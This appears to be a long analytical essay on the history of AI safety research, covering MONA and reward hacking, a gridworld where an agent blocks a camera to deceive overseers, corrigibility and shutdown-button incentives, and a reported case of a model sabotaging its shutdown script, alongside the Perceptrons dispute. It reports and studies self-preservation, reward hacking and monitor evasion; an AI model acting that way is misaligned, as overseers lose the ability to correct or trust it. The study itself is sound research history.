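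That choice limits what an agent can learn. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers can still detect and patch reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm, and that MONA is "probably unnecessary" until systems are substantially more capable. They make an exception for developers who train against a monitor and cannot tolerate even occasional disguised failures. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor cannot detect.

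Heath tried replacing the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, whereas the original runs lasted about a million, and ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking may mean only that the agent had barely learned. Heath's overseer subtracted the estimated probability of hacking from that of good behaviour, and it had learned to estimate both from labelled examples. It could therefore penalise hacks it had already seen, so even a longer run would not test protection against hacks that nobody recognises, which is MONA's main attraction.

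### An experiment that was possible in 2015

The setup now called Camera Dropbox is ten years older than MONA. Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky about tools, suggested a toy model for discussing control without loaded words such as "autonomy", and Stuart Armstrong described one in *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). A robot pushes blocks into a hole while a camera watches, ready to switch it off once a block goes in. Each block in the hole has a 99% chance of earning the robot its single reward. A second block would raise that chance to 99.99%, which is enough to give the robot a reason to obstruct the camera.

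A commenter thought building a working version would be about as much work as a master's project. Gwern Branwen and another programmer soon built one that runs in a web browser, which Branwen describes in *DQN agent in toy control problem*. It used a neural network because he considered the number of possible boards, about 5 × 10¹⁶, too large for a table. That figure includes boards covered with robots. One robot and at most six blocks can be arranged on 35 squares in about 59 million ways, and an ordinary computer in 2015 could have handled a table of that size, though perhaps not inside a browser. Camera Dropbox with two boxes on a 4 × 4 grid has fewer than 2,000 arrangements. Farquhar and colleagues solved it with value iteration, a method from the 1950s that fills in a table of values by working backwards from the end.

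Armstrong came close to doing the same thing. For *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017), an animated version with a smaller board, he computed the table himself and watched what the robot did as it planned further ahead. At a depth of 6, it pushed one block into the hole and the camera switched it off. At 17, it began to block the camera. The robot did what its designers wanted when it was short-sighted but deceived them when it planned far enough ahead. MONA's Camera Dropbox experiments showed the same pattern as the horizon grew. Armstrong's version lacked the approval term, which Christiano had described three years earlier. Anyone who combined the two would have had the gridworld half of the MONA paper by about 2017. Krueger's prisoner's dilemma needed no newer technology either.

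The language-model experiments could hardly have been run before about 2022, because they required a model that could write passable tests and summaries and that researchers could afford to train by reinforcement learning. They are also the more persuasive experiments, because nobody planned for a model to convey nationality through tone.

### What held the work back

Critics did object, mostly in comments, that an AI could get around myopia, and Demski says he half believed one such objection. Yudkowsky and Ngo wrote longer critiques, but on other grounds. Demski is also the only person on record whose research such a belief may have diverted, and he was soon writing about myopia at MIRI. Armstrong also had ties to MIRI, and he had the model and the code.

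A comment on Armstrong's 2015 post suggests a different kind of discouragement. The commenter ranked problems by how much concern they justified, and wanted to change the toy model so that it would force people past the easiest levels. The commenter feared that academics would be tempted to stop at those levels because they could be sure of getting a paper out of them, while the hard problems with astronomical stakes lay at levels that no running code could yet model. The commenter was making the steering claim about the same environment that DeepMind used ten years later, and treated an experiment's ease as a drawback. It is unknown whether the comment changed anyone's plans.

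The later results address part of what critics doubted. The control-incentive theorem holds however capable the agent is, but like the guarantee for the counterfactual oracle, it assumes that the agent pursues only what training rewards. The experiments tested weak systems, with hacks that took two steps or a few dozen. Neither the theorem nor the experiments show how well an overseer would judge a single step proposed by a much cleverer system, so the brainwashing objection still stands on that point.

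It is hard to argue that people spent the intervening years badly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed that a neural network could learn a task from human comparisons of its behaviour, and companies later trained their chatbots with versions of that method. The gridworld experiment would have taken a competent programmer a few weeks, so nobody had to give up such work to do it. Running it earlier would probably have helped only modestly, since even the MONA paper, which eventually reported it, advises against using the method yet. An earlier result might have mattered most around 2022, when companies were deciding how to train language models on longer tasks and had no tested example of what a model could learn from being rewarded only for final outcomes.

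## The research done instead: MIRI's mathematical programme

The steering claim depends on what researchers did with the time they did not spend on restrictions. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser defended MIRI's choice to three sceptical visitors: Karnofsky, who was still running GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysics researcher there who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, which it had edited and paraphrased, so the wording may not be the speakers' own. Steinhardt drafted the accompanying summary of disagreements (MIRI, 2014), but Yudkowsky thought the draft stated his views badly and wrote his own entries.

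### Whether safety can come later

Yudkowsky knew of no technique that could turn a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI. He expected success only from a project that had worked towards safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design quite differently from software that merely has to work. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later a developer could add it. He thought building it in from the start would take less technical work but much more outreach.

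They came closest to agreement on machine learning. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system from Google into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would, if people understood its learning algorithm well and it only formed beliefs about the world. He was more nervous about components that choose actions, and most nervous about any that decide how the system rewrites its own code. Existing algorithms did not worry him much at the power they had then, but they would if they ran on a computer the size of the moon.

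The sharpest dispute was about testing. Yudkowsky accepted that a thousand successful trials are strong evidence about the next trial of the same kind, but a superintelligence would be acting in circumstances that no test had covered. For example, suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests. A statistician can correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than about 0.03% of situations like those tested. But if one situation in a hundred after release is of a kind the testers never produced, and the system always fails there, it will fail at least 1% of the time, over thirty times the statistician's limit.

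Yudkowsky's own example was an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It makes them happy while that is the only way to get smiles, but once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers the universe with them. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI with such a crude goal would be too badly built to become powerful. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, and that a system that could not cope would not even reach human level. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference between happiness and smiles, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. An AI can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but nothing in its experience would show it that its goal is wrong.

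Later experiments support parts of both positions. Yudkowsky recalled once suggesting to Bostrom that a bank's neural network might reject people with names common among black Americans even if the bank hid applicants' race from it, and said something similar had since happened. In the MONA paper's loan experiment, the model likewise found a way to use nationality that its monitor rarely caught. A good test record had concealed what the system was doing, as Yudkowsky warned. But researchers discovered this by training an ordinary model and changing its inputs, the kind of work Steinhardt and Amodei favoured.

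Steinhardt and Amodei were more accurate than Yudkowsky about how soon oracles could be built. Steinhardt described a program that understands English as well as people do and answers questions, and both men considered it fairly plausible. Yudkowsky thought that an oracle with no goals at all might take fifty years longer than Friendly AI, because he expected any advanced AI to help design itself, which requires goals. Within ten years, companies were selling something close to Steinhardt's program. Steinhardt and Amodei also thought it should not be too hard to examine an oracle's internal state. Yudkowsky expected it to be opaque at first and only partly readable later, which has so far been true of language models.

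### The dismissal, in person

Amodei also suggested making an AI store as little as possible between steps, which would leave it less scope to manipulate its operators. Yudkowsky answered that whatever made it manipulate people the first time would do so again after a reset. He compared the whole approach to whack-a-mole. Almost any goal gives a powerful AI reasons to deceive people and avoid correction, he argued, so new problems would keep appearing unless designers aligned its values with theirs. Muehlhauser added that a superintelligence could work out which constraints people were likely to think of and plan around them.

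This is the circumvention dismissal, put directly to two people trained to run experiments, and it did not stop them. In June 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed practical research on reward hacking, harmful side effects and systems that meet unfamiliar situations. The last of these problems is close to Yudkowsky's objection to testing. A year later Amodei co-authored Christiano's paper on learning from human comparisons.

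Karnofsky made a different case for waiting. He thought people would solve the hard philosophical problems more easily once they had an AI to experiment on than through pure theory. Yudkowsky feared that by then there would be too little time. Neither considered that the simple systems of 2013 might already be worth experimenting on.

Yudkowsky's account of how MIRI chose its problems fits poorly with the steering claim. MIRI had put much of its recent effort into the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an AI tries to build a successor and prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a formal system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it also proves *P*. A system that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. It can safely endorse only the proofs of a weaker system, so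 each generation of AIs would have to reason more weakly than the last.

Yudkowsky said repeatedly that this problem might never affect a real AI. He valued it because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on, and he found it extremely hard to extract such problems from the larger one. Muehlhauser added that mathematics attracted brilliant people and was better received in universities. These are reasonable grounds for a small institute to choose a problem, but they don't establish that it was the most important one. A critic of the toy model that became Camera Dropbox had worried that academics would pick problems because they were easy to publish on, and MIRI faced a similar temptation.

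### The button that an agent should not mind

Towards the end of the meeting Yudkowsky offered another example, an agent that does not mind being switched off. Steinhardt pointed out that a programmer can wrap any program so that it checks an input every thousand instructions and stops when it reads a 1. Yudkowsky said this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it. The agent could build a second machine without the wrapper, or cover the off button so that nobody could press it.

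Three years earlier, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had described a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong treated this circumvention argument as a reason to look for a design that would make an AI indifferent to the explosion. He later helped to test that design in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky also co-wrote.

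A corrigible agent is one that tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it. Soares and his co-authors studied the simplest form of correction. An agent acts once, learns whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. They wanted a scoring rule with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
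3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any machines or successors it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The obvious rule gives the agent its normal score if it keeps running and a fixed score if it shuts down on command, but the fixed score is difficult to choose. In this invented example, the task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. The agent can interfere to change that chance to 10% or 90%, but doing so takes 1 point off the task's value.

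| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Obstruct it | Get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent obstructs the button. If it is too high, the agent wants the button pressed and may misbehave on purpose to get someone to press it. At a reward of 10, it leaves the button alone. But the value of continuing changes as the agent works, so a reward that was right at first may become too low or too high.

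Soares and colleagues therefore examined a payment that adjusts itself. On shutdown, an agent that took action *a* receives its shutdown score plus

*f*(*a*) = E[normal score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*].

The second term cancels what the agent expected from shutting down, and the first replaces that with what the agent expected from carrying on. So the agent expects the same total, E[normal score | no press, *a*], with or without a press. It will shut down when told to, and it will not give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

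This equal payment still fails. The formula for the total leaves out what happens after a press, so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Including a feature that stops the machines on command would lower its score from 100 to 99.99. If it omits the feature and someone presses the button, the machines keep running and the shutdown score is minus a million, but the payment rises by a million to compensate, so the total is still 100. The agent omits the feature because 100 is more than 99.99. This violates the fourth requirement, and no penalty is large enough to change the result.

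The agent also has an incentive to get the button pressed when things go badly. In the paper's example, it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss gives an expected score of 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score without a press is 10, and the agent receives 10 after tails as well. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. A stronger agent might take wild gambles after arranging to be shut down if they go badly. Soares and his co-authors thought that a different way of reasoning about conditionals might fix this second fault, but that the first was more central to the method. They left the problem open.

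They also explained why they did not simply penalise deception or block the agent's access to the button. A smarter agent might find a way round such measures, they wrote. They also argued that an agent looking for ways past a penalty is running a search that would harm its makers if it succeeded, and that it is a mistake to build such a search even if one expects it to fail. They compared penalties to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. This argument goes beyond the dismissal that an agent could circumvent its restrictions, because it would apply even to a restriction that held. It is less convincing as advice for a developer who does not know how to build an agent that needs no such restrictions.

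The result's value depends on how closely real systems resemble the agent in the proof. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the findings follow directly from maximising expected utility, without exotic assumptions. But language models have no explicit utility function to adjust. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, even after being told to allow it. MIRI had identified a real concern, but o3 may have done this because its training rewarded finishing tasks, a cause the 2015 proofs do not cover. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, drops the third requirement and defends an AI whose goal is to be shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. Goldstein thinks the worry that it would manipulate people into pressing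 the button is not so serious.

### Logical induction and embedded agency

MIRI's best-known theorem concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so it can't represent uncertainty about a sum the reasoner hasn't finished. In "Logical Induction" (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described an algorithm that gives mathematical statements prices between 0 and 1, as a betting market would. They proved that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. If no such trader can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" has to settle near 10%, long before the algorithm can calculate the digit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and they offered it as a theory of good reasoning.

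In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant began publishing "Embedded Agency", an illustrated account of what MIRI found confusing about agents. Standard theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can consider it as a whole. A real agent is part of its world, smaller than it and made of the same material. It has to reason about a world that includes its own reasoning, and it may alter itself by accident. "Embedded Agency" mainly describes open problems, including how an agent can trust a more capable successor.

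### MIRI's own work on limits

MIRI's researchers also worked on restricted systems. "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016), by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, set out eight research topics. These included impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires, and mild optimisation, which means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes.

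Taylor's "quantilizer", an example of mild optimisation, takes a stock of ordinary actions, such as those a person might try, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. If a random action from the stock causes a disaster with probability *p*, the quantilizer's probability is at most *p*/*q*, since in the worst case all the disastrous actions are in the top fraction. With *p* at one in a million and *q* at 1%, the limit is one in 10,000. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may pick the worst action in the stock. The limit holds however clever the ranking is, but it depends on a safe stock of actions, and the risk adds up over a long series of choices.

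Around the same time, Yudkowsky was writing on Arbital about a "task-directed AGI", which would carry out limited jobs for its users instead of pursuing its own view of the good. He thought this was a more realistic aim for a first AGI than building one trusted to act independently. He wanted it to have low impact, to check with people, and perhaps to avoid modelling human minds in detail. He also considered a boxed system that could output only machine-checked proofs. He thought it might be comparatively safe, but doubted anyone could save the world with it. Although he had written the 2008 dismissals, he was by then working out restrictions himself, as features of an AI that would accept them.

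Armstrong surveyed many of the same ideas in a talk at a MIRI colloquium in 2016. His slides, titled *AI safety*, cover boxed oracles, tool AI, low impact, safe interruption and virtual worlds. One slide describes the counterfactual oracle, a year before he and O'Rourke published it. Another deals with the problem of an AI that discovers its world is simulated. The AI pursues a goal *u* while the simulation is intact and switches to a goal of shutting down once it is not. Armstrong left open how to choose a goal and a world that would be both safe and useful.

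The machine-learning agenda did not last long. Within about a year most of its authors had left MIRI or gone on leave, and MIRI turned to new research that it mostly kept private. Readers who know MIRI only for its theorems could easily miss the agenda, but its existence makes it harder to argue that MIRI thought restrictions were not worth discussing.

### MIRI's verdict on its own programme

In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported limited progress on the private research that had most excited its leaders since 2017, and they began to look for more promising paths. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that MIRI would prioritize policy and public communication. A reader who welcomed the change wondered whether staff hired for technical skill could do such different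 work. Later in 2024, the agent foundations team left. MIRI now argues publicly for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and studies how governments could enforce one.

This outcome weakens the steering claim but does not refute it. A hard problem can be worth working on even if the work fails, and MIRI never promised success. But people who defend the dismissals for freeing researchers to do better work cannot point to a finished method. They have to compare small, fairly certain gains from experiments with a large gain that MIRI's programme did not produce.

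### "Death by problem not assailed"

The best defence of the steering claim is by Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015 to 2023. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he argued that an AI's abilities will at some point begin to spread quickly into new areas, while the good behaviour its makers trained into it will not. He called this the sharp left turn. He compared it to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had descendants, but people became clever enough to invent birth control. He thought most research plans either assumed that nothing similar would happen to AI or hoped to deal with something else first.

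Soares applied this test to one plan after another. He asked what would keep an AI trained to be truthful that way after the turn. He argued that if Drexler divides the work among limited services, either they are too weak to matter or one of them contains an AGI, and the whole problem remains. Soares did not want these people to stop, and he praised work on reading models' internal states. He objected to the distribution of effort, expecting "death by problem not assailed". At least nine of the approaches he counted seemed to him to avoid the central difficulty, while about three that MIRI supported addressed part of it.

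If Soares is right, we may learn about a weak system by experimenting on it, yet learn nothing useful about the problem that kills people. His reasoning does not depend on an AI escaping a particular box, so showing that a box holds does not refute it. He also said he would not simply wait for evidence because he did not expect much more of it before the turn.

Christiano, whose plan for getting a model to report what it knows was among those criticised, replied that he thought Soares's picture was too vague to guide anyone. His own group, the Alignment Research Center, wrote down specific ways in which an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching internally for better policies or inventing new ways to think, and asked whether its methods would still work in those cases. He had found real difficulties but nothing that ruled the approach out.

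John Wentworth, whose research Soares had liked better, objected that stating the problem precisely may itself be the hard part, in which case working on the parts that are already clear could take forever. He also thought Christiano's method would overlook dangers nobody had yet imagined. Christiano answered with what he admitted was an unfair caricature of a sceptic who tells a cryptographer that fixing a known attack misses the real difficulty, which is that security is hard. He said that by "concrete" he meant having examples, not a formal definition, and Wentworth largely accepted the reply. Christiano's group was doing theory too, so they disagreed about how to choose problems. His reply does weaken the argument that working on the problems we have thought of is beside the point because there will be something we have not thought of.

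Armstrong's reply does more damage to the steering claim because he had spent years on the kind of theory that claim defends. He now ran a company with Rebecca Gorman that trained image classifiers to notice when their instructions were ambiguous. If the training photographs show happy faces with "HAPPY" written on them and sad faces with "SAD" written on them, a classifier cannot tell whether it should read the face or the word. Their classifier was meant to recognise both possibilities when shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and to ask which was intended. Armstrong said that philosophy and mathematics had been useful but had gone as far as they could, perhaps only for now, and that practical experiments were needed and had already improved his theory. Soares thought that asking about ambiguous cases was worth doing but shallow, because it assumes that developers can point an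 AI at a goal.

He said he had worked on the problem for a few years and failed. He expected that, at the pace of the previous decade, research like MIRI's would need about a century to produce an adequate understanding of minds. He concluded that many more people should try. One could also conclude that the earlier researchers would have lost little by spending a few months on something else.

### What a few experiments would have cost

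The field was tiny in the years when the choice mattered. MIRI had one or two full-time researchers in 2013 and about seven by 2016, and spent roughly $1 million to $2 million a year. Bostrom's institute in Oxford had a few more people, who also worked on other subjects. Muehlhauser said at the 2013 meeting that there was almost nobody to engage with. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, used a gift from Elon Musk to fund 37 projects with about $7 million. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* repeated an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers and called this far too few.

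The experiments that were possible before 2016 were cheap. An open gatekeeper game needed $2,000 in payments and someone to organise it. A gridworld that combined the camera with approval would have taken a programmer a few weeks, and a study of whether chess players notice a program's planted blunders perhaps a few months. With analysis and writing, all of this would have taken one person roughly a year, at a cost of about $100,000. MIRI spent something like $5 million to $10 million from 2012 to 2016, so the experiments would have taken 1% to 2% of its budget. These are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the experiments to have seriously reduced the money available for mathematics.

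Outside assessments of the mathematics were mixed. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it reported that its reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Its summary of a discussion with its technical advisers compared the papers under review to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Karnofsky, who had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, was directing this grantmaking. But in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher thought very highly of the work on logical induction. A year of modest experiments would not obviously have been worth less than an average year of the programme, though it might well have been worth less than the year that produced logical induction.

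MIRI's researchers rejected restrictions partly because a clever AI would get round them, and their preference for theory shaped whom they hired. Steinhardt told them in 2013 that mathematicians might not have the right skills. By choosing problems for mathematicians, MIRI ended up with staff who were less likely to think of experiments. A dismissal could plausibly delay research in this way without anyone abandoning a project, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Demski is the only one of the staff known to have described such a leaning in himself. Later work has not settled the question that most concerned MIRI, because experiments on current models cannot show what happens after a sharp left turn and MIRI's theorems describe agents that nobody has built.

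The steering claim best justifies having some people work on the hardest problem when almost nobody else would. It does not explain why none of the cheap experiments could be done at the same time. Steinhardt and Amodei had the skills, and Karnofsky would soon have the money. But in the 62 pages of transcript, none of the five proposed an experiment they could have run that year.

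## An earlier charge of delay: Perceptrons and neural networks

The complaints about boxing rest mostly on people's memories. A historian checked a similar complaint from researchers who worked on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. These researchers had long blamed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for holding up the field until the mid-1980s with their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

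*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the dispute from research papers, press reports, letters and interviews with 42 people. The interviewees included Minsky and Papert, several people who had built the early machines, and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which had funded the most famous of them.

### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell designed the perceptron in the late 1950s to learn to classify patterns from examples. The Office of Naval Research announced it in Washington in July 1958. In a simulation, it learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

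The first perceptron that Rosenblatt's team built, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 points. Each of its 512 association units received signals from up to 40 of these points and sent a signal to eight output units. Only the connections to the output units could change. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of those connections would perform a task, his learning rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

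Minsky, who had gone to school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences for years. Minsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit symbols and rules. In about 1963 he and Papert began a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the work, and said it came partly from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading applications. His complaint about waste was a steering claim about machines that already existed.

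### Four inequalities

The simplest limit concerns a single threshold unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0. Training can change *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one input is 1. To compute it, the unit would need:

1. *b* ≤ 0, so that it stays off when both inputs are 0
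2. *w*₁ + *b* > 0, so that the first input alone turns it on
3. *w*₂ + *b* > 0, so that the second input alone turns it on
4. *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, so that it stays off when both inputs are 1

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. No values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* satisfy both, so training cannot find any that work.

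XOR is the smallest case of parity, which is whether an odd or even number of points are on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives signals from the whole retina. Each association unit in the Mark 1 received signals from at most a tenth of it.

They proved a similar limit for connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. In a simplified version of the argument, each association unit receives input from only a small patch, and four long figures differ only at their ends. The first figure is in separate pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both ends leaves the figure in pieces again. If no unit receives input from both ends, the effects of the two changes on the output unit's total add up. The total would therefore have to satisfy the same four inequalities as before.

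Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see these properties at a glance either. Nobody can tell by looking whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception.

### A guess about deeper networks

One hidden unit, placed between the inputs and the output, is enough to compute XOR. Suppose the output unit adds the two inputs, and the hidden unit subtracts 2 from that total when both inputs are on. The total is then 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on, and 0 when both are on, so an output unit that switches on above 0.5 gives the right answer in every case.

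Researchers knew this long before the book. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain why networks needed more layers, and added that nobody had found a general way to train the inner ones. In 1962, Rosenblatt listed training the inner layers as an unsolved problem.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing about whether such training was possible. In a short passage near the end of the book, they gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem. Many readers took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless, although its theorems covered only the simple networks.

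### The groups that left before 1969

Two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks by about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* appeared. One was Bernard Widrow's at Stanford. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with several adjustable layers. But the group's learning rule worked very well in adaptive antennas, so Widrow moved to signal processing. Engineers later used the rule in modems and to cancel telephone echoes. When Widrow read *Perceptrons*, he thought it irrelevant to the more complicated networks he had been studying.

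The other group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), was running out of money and finding that each improvement took more work than the last. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach its members the programming language LISP and began building a mobile robot, Shakey, with symbolic methods.

These dates rule out the book as the reason the two groups left, but not Minsky's earlier criticism. He had published some of it in 1961, and Olazaran found that researchers knew most of his arguments by the mid-1960s. Charles Rosen, who led the SRI work, said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Widrow and Nils Nilsson, another member of the SRI group, attributed the move more to their own failure to make progress. The criticism and the technical difficulty probably both contributed, but the interviews can't show how much each did.

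Rosenblatt, who led the third group, was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, when he died in a boating accident in 1971. Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and others kept working on neural networks during the 1970s, more often in psychology or neuroscience than in AI. Grossberg, who taught at MIT until 1975, remembered "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

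### The money

A few funders strongly influenced the field. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s, and a disproportionate share went to MIT and Stanford. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes AI's growth as largely dependent on public money, most of it from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA).

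Marvin Denicoff, one of the former ONR officials, said that his office could offer about $40,000 to $50,000 at a time, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. He thought this was because Rosenblatt did not promise a large practical payoff. Marshall Yovits, the other official, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

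The critics may still have influenced the funders. Rosen took up to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for Shakey, partly because some of those he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group had worked on them. But there were also causes unrelated to Minsky. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military budget required Pentagon-funded research to have direct military relevance. A Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants.

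Olazaran could not establish exactly when Rosenblatt's support fell. Rosenblatt and Block were dead, and the officials were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. Jon Guice later made the agencies his main subject in "Controversy and the State: Lord ARPA and Intelligent Computing" (1998).

### A method that found no takers

The field revived in the mid-1980s, helped greatly by back-propagation, a method for training hidden units. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. The method works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection to reduce the error. It requires units whose output changes gradually, because most small adjustments leave a threshold unit's output unchanged and so don't show how to reduce the error.

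Paul Werbos had developed much the same method as a graduate student at Harvard. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, proposed replacing threshold units with gradual ones, and presented it as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By his account, Minsky called the work unpromising. In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training perceptrons with several layers. A Harvard scientist told him it was clear and would work, but was not important enough for a doctorate. Werbos applied his method to political forecasting instead and finished his thesis in 1974. In 1981 he proposed a project on neural networks at MIT, again without success.

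Minsky confirmed part of this. He brought up the episode himself while answering a question about funding, although Olazaran had to supply Werbos's name. He said he had known about the idea but thought it impractical, because learning was slow and would probably get stuck at a poor solution that no small change could improve.

This is much stronger evidence of delay than anything in the AI safety cases, because a named person had a workable method, offered it to a leading critic and then applied it to something else. But it doesn't establish that the book caused the delay. Minsky's reasons were technical, Harvard, not Minsky, decided what counted as a thesis, and the claim that loyalty to the book influenced the reception was Werbos's own guess. Control engineers had also published closely related methods by 1969, so other people could have made the connection.

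It is also unclear how much an earlier start would have achieved. Papert said in 1988 that the new demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He had an interest in making them look minor, but if he was right, small experiments came more than ten years late. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the perceptron controversy* argued that someone could have built special hardware for useful networks twenty years earlier, but that it would have needed a probably unaffordable amount of silicon.

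### How the refutation became official history

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that the story of a decisive refutation grew out of symbolic AI's success. As symbolic AI gained institutions, money and authority, its supporters came to treat the book *Perceptrons* as proof that they had chosen the right approach. In 1976 two of its leaders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, cited the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. In 1981 Minsky said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, and that "our book put a stop to those".

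The story changed after neural networks revived. By 1988 Papert was saying that the AI community had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, although more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do. In *One AI or Many?*, reproduced on The Daily Papert, he wrote that the standard history gave him a role in a "romantic story" that added to the excitement around neural networks. The story of a decisive refutation was thus useful to both sides, because it justified the winners' choice in the 1970s and made the losers' return more dramatic in the 1980s. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) borrows the distinction between this "official-history mode" and a "research-area mode" from Olazaran and another sociologist, Trevor Pinch.

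Olazaran's explanation is more open to question than his dates. He worked in a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority cannot explain who wins a scientific dispute, because the outcome of the dispute determines which side counts as superior. He therefore concluded that Rosenblatt lost for lack of allies and resources. But his own interviews also support a simpler explanation, that nobody in the 1960s could train a network's inner layers.

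### Evidence that the AI safety cases lack

Some people made a similar leap about AI safety, from "a superintelligence would get out of this box" to "do not study boxes". But the perceptron dispute was about working machines, and Minsky and Papert's theorems had a stated scope, so Block could point out which networks they did not cover. The AI safety dismissals were informal arguments about systems nobody had built, which made it harder to tell where they stopped applying. The perceptron groups also depended on agencies that could move large sums to a rival approach, whereas boxing research had hardly any funding to lose.

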